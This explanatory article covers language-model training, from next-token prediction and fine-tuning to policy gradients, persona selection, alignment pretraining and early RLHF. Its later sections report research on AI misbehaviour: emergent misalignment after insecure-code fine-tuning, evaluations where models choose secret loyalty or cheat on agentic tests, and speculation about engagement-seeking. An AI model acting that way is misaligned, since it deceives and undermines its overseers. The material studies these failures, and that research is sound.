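# How language models are trained: pretraining, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

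## What a language model is and what it means to train one with rewards

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. It can write an answer, an essay or a working program by repeatedly picking a next word and adding it to the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a judge or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model scores the answers by predicting what human judges would prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system judges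 them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores them, such as a unit test for a piece of code.

### Tokens, probabilities and parameters

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Developers choose the vocabulary's size. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and the smallest, meant for phones, has 64,256, so the same passage takes more tokens in the smallest model.

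At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If only three tokens were possible and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it.

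To write, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers differ. The program divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example, the leading token's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Nathan Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, the preparatory slides for a course on post-training, separates the distribution, which training changes, from the sampling procedure, which a developer can change without training.

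What training changes, concretely, is the model's parameters: the numbers inside the network that determine the scores. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion of them. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. For text prediction the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

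new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program then repeats this with another batch of text.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user types, "A shop sells pens at 3 for £2. What do 12 pens cost?" Twelve pens make four sets of three, so the answer is £8. Three possible replies show what each kind of training rewards.

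- **Answer A:** "12 pens are 4 sets of 3, so they cost £8." It is plain and correct.
- **Answer B:** "Great question! With this lovely offer, your 12 pens come to just £6. Happy writing!" It is polished and friendly, and wrong.
- **Answer C:** "A shop sells rulers at 5 for £3. What do 20 rulers cost?" It sets another exercise and answers nothing.

Answer C is a reasonable prediction of text, because on a worksheet one exercise usually follows another, though it looks like a malfunction to anyone used to chatbots. A base model, which is a model after pretraining and before any further training, often behaves like this. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's GPT-3 model might well produce more requests of the same form,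 such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced the problem to the training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out a user's task.

Base models sometimes do give the right answer. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models produced the correct name, but post-training changed the text around it.

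### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning developed around problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and its vocabulary reflects that. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is its answer. If x is the prompt and y is an answer, the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces exactly y when given x.

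A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training. For the pen question, a rollout is a sentence or two, but in longer tasks it can include many steps. The K2-Horizon models, for instance, act in a software sandbox, use a search engine or deal with a simulated customer before a verifier (a program that checks the outcome) assigns a score.

That score is the reward, R(x, y), a single number. A verifier that compares the final figure with 8 would give answer A a reward of 1 and the other two 0. A judge that prefers warm answers and doesn't check the sum might give B the highest reward. The training algorithm doesn't correct for this, because the developers' idea of a good answer affects reinforcement learning only through R.

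The aim is to choose parameters that make the expected reward as high as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

The symbol E stands for an average over the training prompts and the answers that the policy samples. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that the reward is typically zero at every token until the last, when the whole answer receives its score. A policy that writes 500 tokens therefore gets a single score, which doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it.

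Ordinary gradient descent cannot use that number directly. It would have to calculate how a tiny change in a parameter alters the reward, and between the two stand a random draw of tokens and a verdict that may come from a person or a test program. Policy-gradient methods need only the verdict. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small neural networks long before language models of the present kind existed. In current notation the rule is:

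gradient of J = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)]

The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer y more likely. The term R − b is the answer's reward minus a baseline b, which is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely, in proportion to the gap. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, describes the two terms as "which action?" and "how good was it?"

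The derivation starts from the expected reward for a prompt, which is the sum of π(y|x) × R(x, y) over all possible answers. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the parameters, so only π needs to be differentiated, and by the chain rule its gradient equals π × ∇ log π. The factor π in front turns the sum into an average over sampled answers, which a computer can estimate by generating a batch of answers and scoring them. The baseline b drops out of the average because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying each gradient by the same constant b still gives a total of 0.

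A model with one parameter shows why a baseline is useful even though it makes no difference on average. The model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), where w is the parameter, and otherwise answers "no". Williams shows that, for a unit of this type, ∇ log π is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". In this example, w starts at 0, so p is 0.5, and "yes" earns a reward of 1 while "no" earns 0.

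| Sampled answer | Change in w with no baseline | Change in w with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| "No" | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a learning rate of 1, both columns raise w by 0.25 on average, which takes the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to about 0.56. Without the baseline, w changes only when the model samples "yes", whereas with the baseline, either answer raises w by the same amount. Real models have noisier gradients, and no baseline removes all the noise, but reducing it allows a usable gradient estimate from fewer rollouts.

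Williams proved that the average update of any REINFORCE algorithm moves in a direction that does not lower expected reward, and that with one constant learning rate it points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. Because the theorem is about averages, a single update from a small batch can still make the policy worse. The theorem also takes the reward as given, so training with a careless judge makes answer B more likely by the same mathematics that makes answer A more likely with a sound verifier.

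### Imitation and reinforcement

Developers can also train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. If y* is the example answer to prompt x, each update follows ∇ log π(y*|x). The policy-gradient rule uses the same gradient, but it applies it to an answer the model generated and weights it by R − b, where SFT uses a fixed weight of 1. Reinforcement can therefore make an answer more or less likely, depending on its score.

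Imitation requires someone who can write a good answer, whereas reinforcement requires only a way to recognise one, which is far easier for many tasks. Lambert's example is poetry, where most readers can say which of two poems is better but few could write either. Reinforcement can also directly lower the probability of an answer that the model samples and that gets a low score. Imitation lowers an answer's probability only as a side effect of raising another's, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

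Imitation gives the model a target at every token, while reinforcement gives it one score for a whole response, or rollout. In the simpler algorithms, every token in a rollout receives the same weight, including the correct early steps of a solution that goes wrong on its last line. Training favors the good steps only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in successful answers.

A more serious limit is that reinforcement works only on answers the policy samples. If every rollout on the pen question ends in £6, every reward is the same, R − b is always zero, and the parameters don't change. Imitation could supply the missing answer from the start. The results of reinforcement learning therefore depend heavily on the starting model, and the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones is largely about how often the base model already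 finds the right answer.

### KL divergence

Because a reward is an imperfect measure of quality, developers often restrict how far reinforcement learning may move the policy. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the reference policy, and measure the distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ ref) = sum over answers of π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x))

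The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every answer and positive otherwise. If the yes-or-no model's reference policy says "yes" half the time and its trained policy says it 90% of the time, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and its direction has to be stated. If the reference policy had said "yes" only 1% of the time, the move to 90% would have produced a divergence of 3.82. The divergence is therefore much larger when training makes a very rare answer dominant than when it does the same for a common one.

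Developers who use the divergence as a brake subtract it from the reward, so that training maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

where β is a number they choose. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves more freedom to chase reward. Let "yes" earn 1, "no" earn 0, and β be 0.5. Going from 50% to 90% then gains 0.40 in expected reward for a penalty of 0.18, which is worth it. Going from 1% to 90% gains 0.89 for a penalty of 1.91, and training would settle on a much smaller change. For real answers the sum has far too many terms to compute, so the program estimates it from the rollouts, averaging the logarithm of π(y|x)/ref(y|x) over the answers it has already sampled.

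### The usual order of the stages

1. **Pretraining:** the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code.
2. **Mid-training:** the same kind of prediction continues on smaller, selected data, often with worked reasoning.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model imitates good answers to example prompts.
4. **Reinforcement learning from preferences (RLHF or RLAIF):** the policy's own answers earn rewards based on the preferences of human or AI judges.
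5. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:** a verifier scores the policy's answers to problems whose results a program can check.

Developers don't always follow this order. For its largest model, the K2 Team went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning, which it used to train five copies of the model, each in a different domain. It then merged the copies into one model and did supervised fine-tuning last.

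## Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning: learning to predict text

Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning all minimise the same loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. They use different text, and fine-tuning also differs in which tokens count towards the loss. Next-token prediction trains on a fixed dataset, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) notes, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs.

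### The cross-entropy loss

For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average penalty per token:

L = −(1/N) × sum over t of log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a half-trained model reads "Water" and must predict the rest of "Water boils at 100 degrees", with each word as one token.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| boils | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
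| 100 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The total loss is 3.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the average is 0.92. The four probabilities multiply to 0.025, and −log(0.025) is also 3.69, so lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole sentence. Raising e to the power of the average gives 2.5, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely words at each step.

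With softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the right token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. At "boils", the update therefore pushes the right token's score up with a strength of 0.75 and pushes each wrong token's score down in proportion to its probability. Text that the model already predicts well changes it little, so at "degrees" the upward push is only 0.20.

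The loss per token depends on how a model's vocabulary splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models usually convert it to bits per byte, where lower is better. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch, gives this figure for several base models on worked maths solutions that none of them had seen. Microsoft's base model scored 0.384, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.379 and Google's Gemma 4 31B 0.428.

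Next-token training pushes a model to match how often people write something, whether or not it is true. Suppose that after "Water boils at", 70% of documents continue with "100" and 30% with "212", the Fahrenheit figure. A model that gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.61 nats. Giving "100" a probability of 0.9 raises the average to 0.76. These losses would be the same if the 30% were mistaken. The remaining 0.61 nats are the entropy of the text, a measure of its unpredictability, which training cannot reduce.

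### Why text needs no labels

Pretraining text doesn't need human labels, as pictures do when training an image classifier, because each token is the correct prediction for the tokens before it. Microsoft AI pretrained on passages of 16,384 tokens, each of which provides 16,383 predictions to train on. The network makes these predictions in parallel, because the training program always supplies the true earlier tokens, even where the model would have predicted something else. Microsoft AI used batches of 134 million tokens, so its 30 trillion tokens of pretraining allowed about 224,000 updates.

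Nobody has to label the text by hand, but preparing it takes a lot of work. Microsoft AI stripped menus and footers from web pages, removed duplicates at several stages, filtered out spam and tried to exclude anything written by an AI. About 55% of the training tokens were code and 15% were general web text. High-quality maths text was scarce, at around 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft AI trained the model on it more than five times on average. The company used only a small fraction of the general multilingual text available.

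### What a low loss requires

A model can at first reduce its loss by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other. To reduce it further, it has to learn other things, such as arithmetic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. If each digit of the answer, 9,716, is one token, a model that can't predict the result gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, for a total loss of 9.2 nats. A model that can multiply has almost no loss on these digits. Similarly, a model that has learned the rules of chess predicts games better because it assigns almost no probability to illegal moves.

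Predicting the text of a story requires some model of the people in it. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David but doesn't know something about him. In the model's continuation, David had been after the same job for months and wrote her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

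Models do not learn these abilities at the same time. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that researchers should study how models develop during training, cite work in which syntax emerged before semantics. They also cite a finding that smooth loss curves hide sudden gains in particular skills, which researchers can see only when they split the loss by type of example. A skill like multiplication affects few tokens, so learning it barely changes the average loss.

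A model can also lower its loss by memorising text without understanding it. Duplicated web pages make this more likely, so Microsoft AI capped the number of passes over any dataset at eight. Before mid-training, the company measured how much of the recent improvement on each source came from tokens the model now predicted with near-certainty, at a loss below 0.01, and gave sources with a high share fewer further passes. The argument that prediction requires knowledge and reasoning therefore applies to text the model has not seen, and developers judge progress on text they have kept out of training.

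### Scaling, from Chinchilla to current practice

Loss falls with computing power in a regular way. Microsoft AI fits it with the curve

L = A × C^(−α) + E

where C is the computing power spent on training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants estimated from smaller runs. The returns diminish steeply. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the removable part of the loss by only 11%. The curve is still very useful, because a developer can train a series of small models, extend the line and predict what a large one will reach. Biderman and colleagues call this a notable exception in a field that rarely predicts anything before training. Laboratories use the forecasts to plan runs and to notice early when one has gone wrong.

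The curve doesn't show how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The compute a run needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on a fixed budget, a model twice as large can be trained on only about half as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained to test it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) implies the same ratio when it describes 100 billion tokens for a model of 1.7 billion parameters as roughly three times the Chinchilla optimum.

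Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla optimum, which minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model takes more compute to train to a given quality, but less to generate each answer. That matters for a product with many users, and also for reinforcement learning, which has to generate enormous numbers of rollouts. Microsoft AI says its main runs use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

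The distinction between active and total parameters complicates comparisons with 2022. Microsoft's model is a mixture of experts, some of whose layers contain 512 small sub-networks and use eight of them for each token. About 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active at a time. Thirty trillion tokens is about 865 per active parameter, but only 31 per total parameter. Microsoft AI puts the Chinchilla optimum for models of this kind at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, several times the older figure, so "Chinchilla-optimal" no longer refers to a single ratio.

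Extrapolation from small models can also mislead. Microsoft AI trained two models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens. One model's data mixture favoured science and maths, and the other's favoured code. The science-heavy mixture had the lower loss on held-out scientific text in small trials and early in the large run, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it midway and finished ahead. The reason was probably two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. They helped the small models, but the large model seems to have run out of new things to learn from them.

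### Putting a question to a base model

A base model given only a question may continue it as if it were part of a worksheet or a forum thread. Even finished assistants do this when the usual chat format is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the raw text "Please write me a poem about cats", without marking it as a user's message. The model added a closing quotation mark, then the technical metadata of a programming notebook.

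The remedy is to give the model a document in which a good answer is the likely continuation. In 2021 Anthropic researchers put fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful assistant, before the user's question, and the base model continued in the same manner. Microsoft AI began its reinforcement learning with a similar prompt, a short description of a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. With a prompt like this, the model is much more likely to answer the pen question than to produce another exercise, even though its parameters haven't changed.

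Prompting doesn't always bring out the best a base model can do. As Marks and colleagues point out, a base model can often write good code, but much of the code in its training data is mediocre, and mediocre code is often the more likely continuation. A test's format can also obscure what a model knows. Microsoft AI avoids multiple-choice tests during pretraining partly because small models may not have learned how to read options A to D, so a low score can mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that it doesn't understand the format. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in training so that they could use such tests on their models.

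### Mid-training and the vanishing base model

Mid-training usually uses more selective data, a lower learning rate and longer passages. Microsoft AI's mid-training used 3.55 trillion tokens in two phases. It raised the share of science and maths to 35%, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. A filter on the science data kept documents that analyse or work through something and dropped those that only state facts. The first phase used passages of about 65,000 tokens and the second about 262,000, so that the model could learn to use information from much earlier in a long text. Tice and colleagues also used mid-training on a smaller scale, with 50 billion tokens after 500 billion tokens of pretraining.

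Many developers also add reasoning traces, which are worked solutions in the step-by-step style of a model that thinks before it answers. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) calls this stage crucial to making reinforcement learning scale well and notes that it overlaps strongly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on full traces. This overlap makes the term "base model" less clear. Lambert considers it unclear whether any "true base model", with little ability to reason step by step, still exists, publicly or inside labs.

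Microsoft's model is the best candidate for a base model that hasn't seen other models' reasoning. Its mid-training data came entirely from the pretraining collection, with no text generated by language models, and the company states that its reinforcement learning began with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". That claim depends on how well the filters worked, because the collection includes web pages up to September 2025 and code up to June 2025, and people had been posting AI-written solutions online for years by then. Textbooks have also always been full of step-by-step solutions written by humans, which the science filter was designed to keep. No base model could have avoided reasoning entirely. Base models that haven't seen other models' reasoning have become rare, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning itself contributes.

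### Supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt x and an example answer y, SFT minimises

L = −(1/|y|) × sum over t of log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the pretraining loss with the prompt left out of the sum. The model reads "A shop sells pens at 3 for £2. What do 12 pens cost?" and pays no penalty for failing to predict it. It pays only for the tokens of "12 pens are 4 sets of 3, so they cost £8" and for the marker that ends the answer. The training program does this with a mask that sets the loss on chosen tokens to zero. Minder and colleagues use the same device in pretraining, where one of their models reads harmful documents without learning to predict them.

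Supervised fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for pretraining and mid-training, then about 4 billion for fine-tuning, from two passes through 2.15 million conversations. That is enough to teach a model to treat the user's text as a request, answer in a certain tone and layout, refuse some requests and stop when it has finished, but it is very little text for learning a subject such as chemistry.

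Microsoft AI periodically fine-tuned a fresh mid-trained model on reasoning traces that an earlier version had produced during reinforcement learning. About a million traces were enough for the new model to match the one that produced them. A set that included traces ending in a wrong answer worked about as well as a set of only successful traces. If the fine-tuned model had been learning mainly which conclusions are true, the wrong answers should have made the model worse. It seems to have learned mainly the form of the reasoning, such as how to break a problem down and check a step.

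The form of the loss explains part of this, because every token of an answer counts equally. In the pen example, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39 nats, whether the token is "8" or an unimportant word like "so". A model can therefore greatly lower its average loss by learning the style of the examples while still getting the sum wrong.

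A second weakness is that training always supplies the true earlier tokens, whereas in use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. The training examples contain few mistakes, so the model learns little about recovering from them. Suppose, to simplify, that each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake the model can't correct. Then about 37% of 100-token answers would have no such mistakes, but fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would. Microsoft's model eventually wrote rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length a model has to correct its own mistakes.

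Adding more examples brings diminishing returns, which Microsoft AI observed well beyond a million traces. It also warns that very large sets narrow the range of answers the model gives, leaving less variety for reinforcement learning to select from. Good examples are also scarce because human experts are slow and expensive, and no examples exist for problems that nobody has solved. Examples from a stronger model are cheap, but they make the student model dependent on it. Microsoft AI refused to use any from other companies' models because it believes ability acquired by imitation is less robust under long reinforcement learning. This is a design principle, and the company's report includes no comparison that tests it.

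### The persona selection model

Next-token prediction also shapes how a model behaves. Its training text includes the words of novelists, trolls, physicists, customer-service agents and fictional robots, and predicting them all well requires being able to write like any of them. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described what this implies for assistants, which they called the "persona selection model". In this model, the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users interact with. They credit the idea to earlier writers and present their post as an attempt to state it clearly and collect the evidence.

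The theory predicts that fine-tuning a model to give answer y to prompt x makes it more like the kind of character who would say y in response to x. This would explain emergent misalignment, a result that is otherwise puzzling. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who quietly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training would have made a malicious character more probable.

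In a variant of the experiment, the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, and training on the same code does not produce broad misalignment. This counts against the explanation that bad training data simply damages a model. Writing insecure code on request is what a cooperative assistant would do. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who plays a bully in the school play.

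In a further experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of such responses. The model answered in German when told to answer as Pangolin.

Assistants also describe themselves in ways their developers had no reason to reward. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example from stories about AI takeover. The result shows that the model drew on those stories to complete the sentence, but it isn't evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had planted the idea.

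Studies of networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. One group found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that largely controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another found that the direction in a network's activity that separates assistant-like from other behaviour already exists in base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked persona vectors through training. These are directions that strengthen a trait when researchers add them to the network's activity while the model is writing. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the fully trained assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that such studies may overstate how much is inherited from pretraining, because inherited patterns may be easier to find with current methods than patterns that post-training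 creates.

### How far the theory reaches

Some behaviour fits this theory badly. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Few human characters act like that. Marks and colleagues reply that the network is simulating a sensible assistant badly, just as an author who doesn't know a fact will get it wrong when writing a clever character's lines. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any inhuman behaviour can be explained as poor simulation.

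In a more informative experiment, the researchers wrote a user message in which a coin toss decides the task: a pleasant probability puzzle for heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model is continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically stayed near even odds. Post-training had changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's lines. This conflicts with a strict reading of the theory, in which post-training refines one character inside an otherwise neutral predictor.

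Marks and colleagues leave open how much the theory omits. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons we cannot see. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism might learn to select whichever character holds each user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character had that goal.

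One argument for the theory is that post-training teaches little that is new and so has to work with the characters already there. That argument weakens as reinforcement learning grows and post-training gets longer. Networks trained by reinforcement learning alone have mastered chess and Go without any human examples, so whatever drives their play is not a character learned from human writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, leaves open both how complete the theory is today and whether it will still hold as post-training grows. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on relying on personas to make superintelligent systems safe, grants that the theory correctly predicts how easily training can select a helpful character, but argues that it is an incomplete description of current models and will be for future ones too.

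Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory did not lose predictive power during 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they give no measurements. That impression is already dated, because according to Lambert, reinforcement learning on balance used more computing power than pretraining by December 2026.

### Alignment pretraining: changing what a model reads about AI

Much of the training text about AI concerns machines that deceive or rebel. If assistants draw on the characters in their training text, these portrayals should affect how they behave. Tice and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

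One model was pretrained on ordinary web text. A second was pretrained on the same text after a filter removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the data. The other two were pretrained on the ordinary text plus synthetic news stories, papers, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic documents for one model showed AIs behaving badly when faced with a high-stakes choice, and those for the other showed them behaving well. All four models then went through identical post-training, with the SFT described above followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

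Each test question described a short scenario with two options, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The figures below give the share of bad choices on the 2,671 questions for which the researchers had also generated synthetic documents. The last column shows the results with a standing instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

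| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Before post-training, the documents about well-behaved AIs cut bad choices by 36 percentage points. After post-training, the reduction relative to the ordinary model was 22 points without an instruction and 25 with it. It was 29 points when the instruction said only that the model was an AI assistant, which was the closest match to how the researchers had prompted the base models. Roughly three-fifths to four-fifths of the effect therefore remained, depending on the prompt. Before post-training, the documents also cut bad choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 textbook questions for which no synthetic documents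 existed.

Documents about badly behaved AIs made the base model slightly more likely to make bad choices, but after post-training it made them less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. When the same kind of documents appeared only in mid-training or just after it, though, the finished models made bad choices about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text.

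These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the synthetic documents closely resemble the questions. Stories about kind AIs in everyday settings, which are less like the questions, worked much worse. The post-training safety data dealt mostly with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, so it did not strongly counteract the pretraining effect. Adding the good documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now a large part of how developers train assistants.

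Later findings differ on how early the text has to come. Tice and colleagues found that half a billion synthetic tokens in a short run after mid-training worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout training. The finished models made bad choices 15% of the time with the short run and 13% with the larger amount. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, a post from the organisation that ran the study, says the team is moving away from full pretraining runs because mid-training is enough and lets it work with larger models.

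Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion in August 2026. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, each written as the desired assistant might react to the passage, and compared this with adding the same comments only at the end of pretraining. Only early insertion improved the model's choices on moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. It beat late insertion by about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Late insertion was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. The two studies may be measuring different things, since recent training on similar text can help a model answer questions that resemble it, while unfamiliar dilemmas require values that generalise. Minder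 and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the fine-tuning answers did not match the character from pretraining, as the persona selection model would predict.

Their post-training was SFT alone, so they did not test the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* did so in March 2026, using a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers fine-tuned one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and gave a third neither set. Each copy then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On a varied set of chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents mostly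 scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

On several tests, the copy trained on stories of misbehaving AIs did better than the copy trained on good examples. OpenAI had no firm explanation, but one hypothesis is that documents of either kind make the possibility of misbehaviour more salient to the model, so it learns good conduct from fewer rollouts during reinforcement learning.

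## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022 are the best-known early example. Developers still use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity and tone.

### Origins in simulated robots and Reddit posts

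A backflip is hard to score with a formula, and just as hard to demonstrate by steering a simulated robot's joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict the choices, then trained the robot's policy on those predictions. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. For an Atari game, a training run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

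When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The early clips showed a clumsy player, so the reward network had learned only part of what makes good play. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

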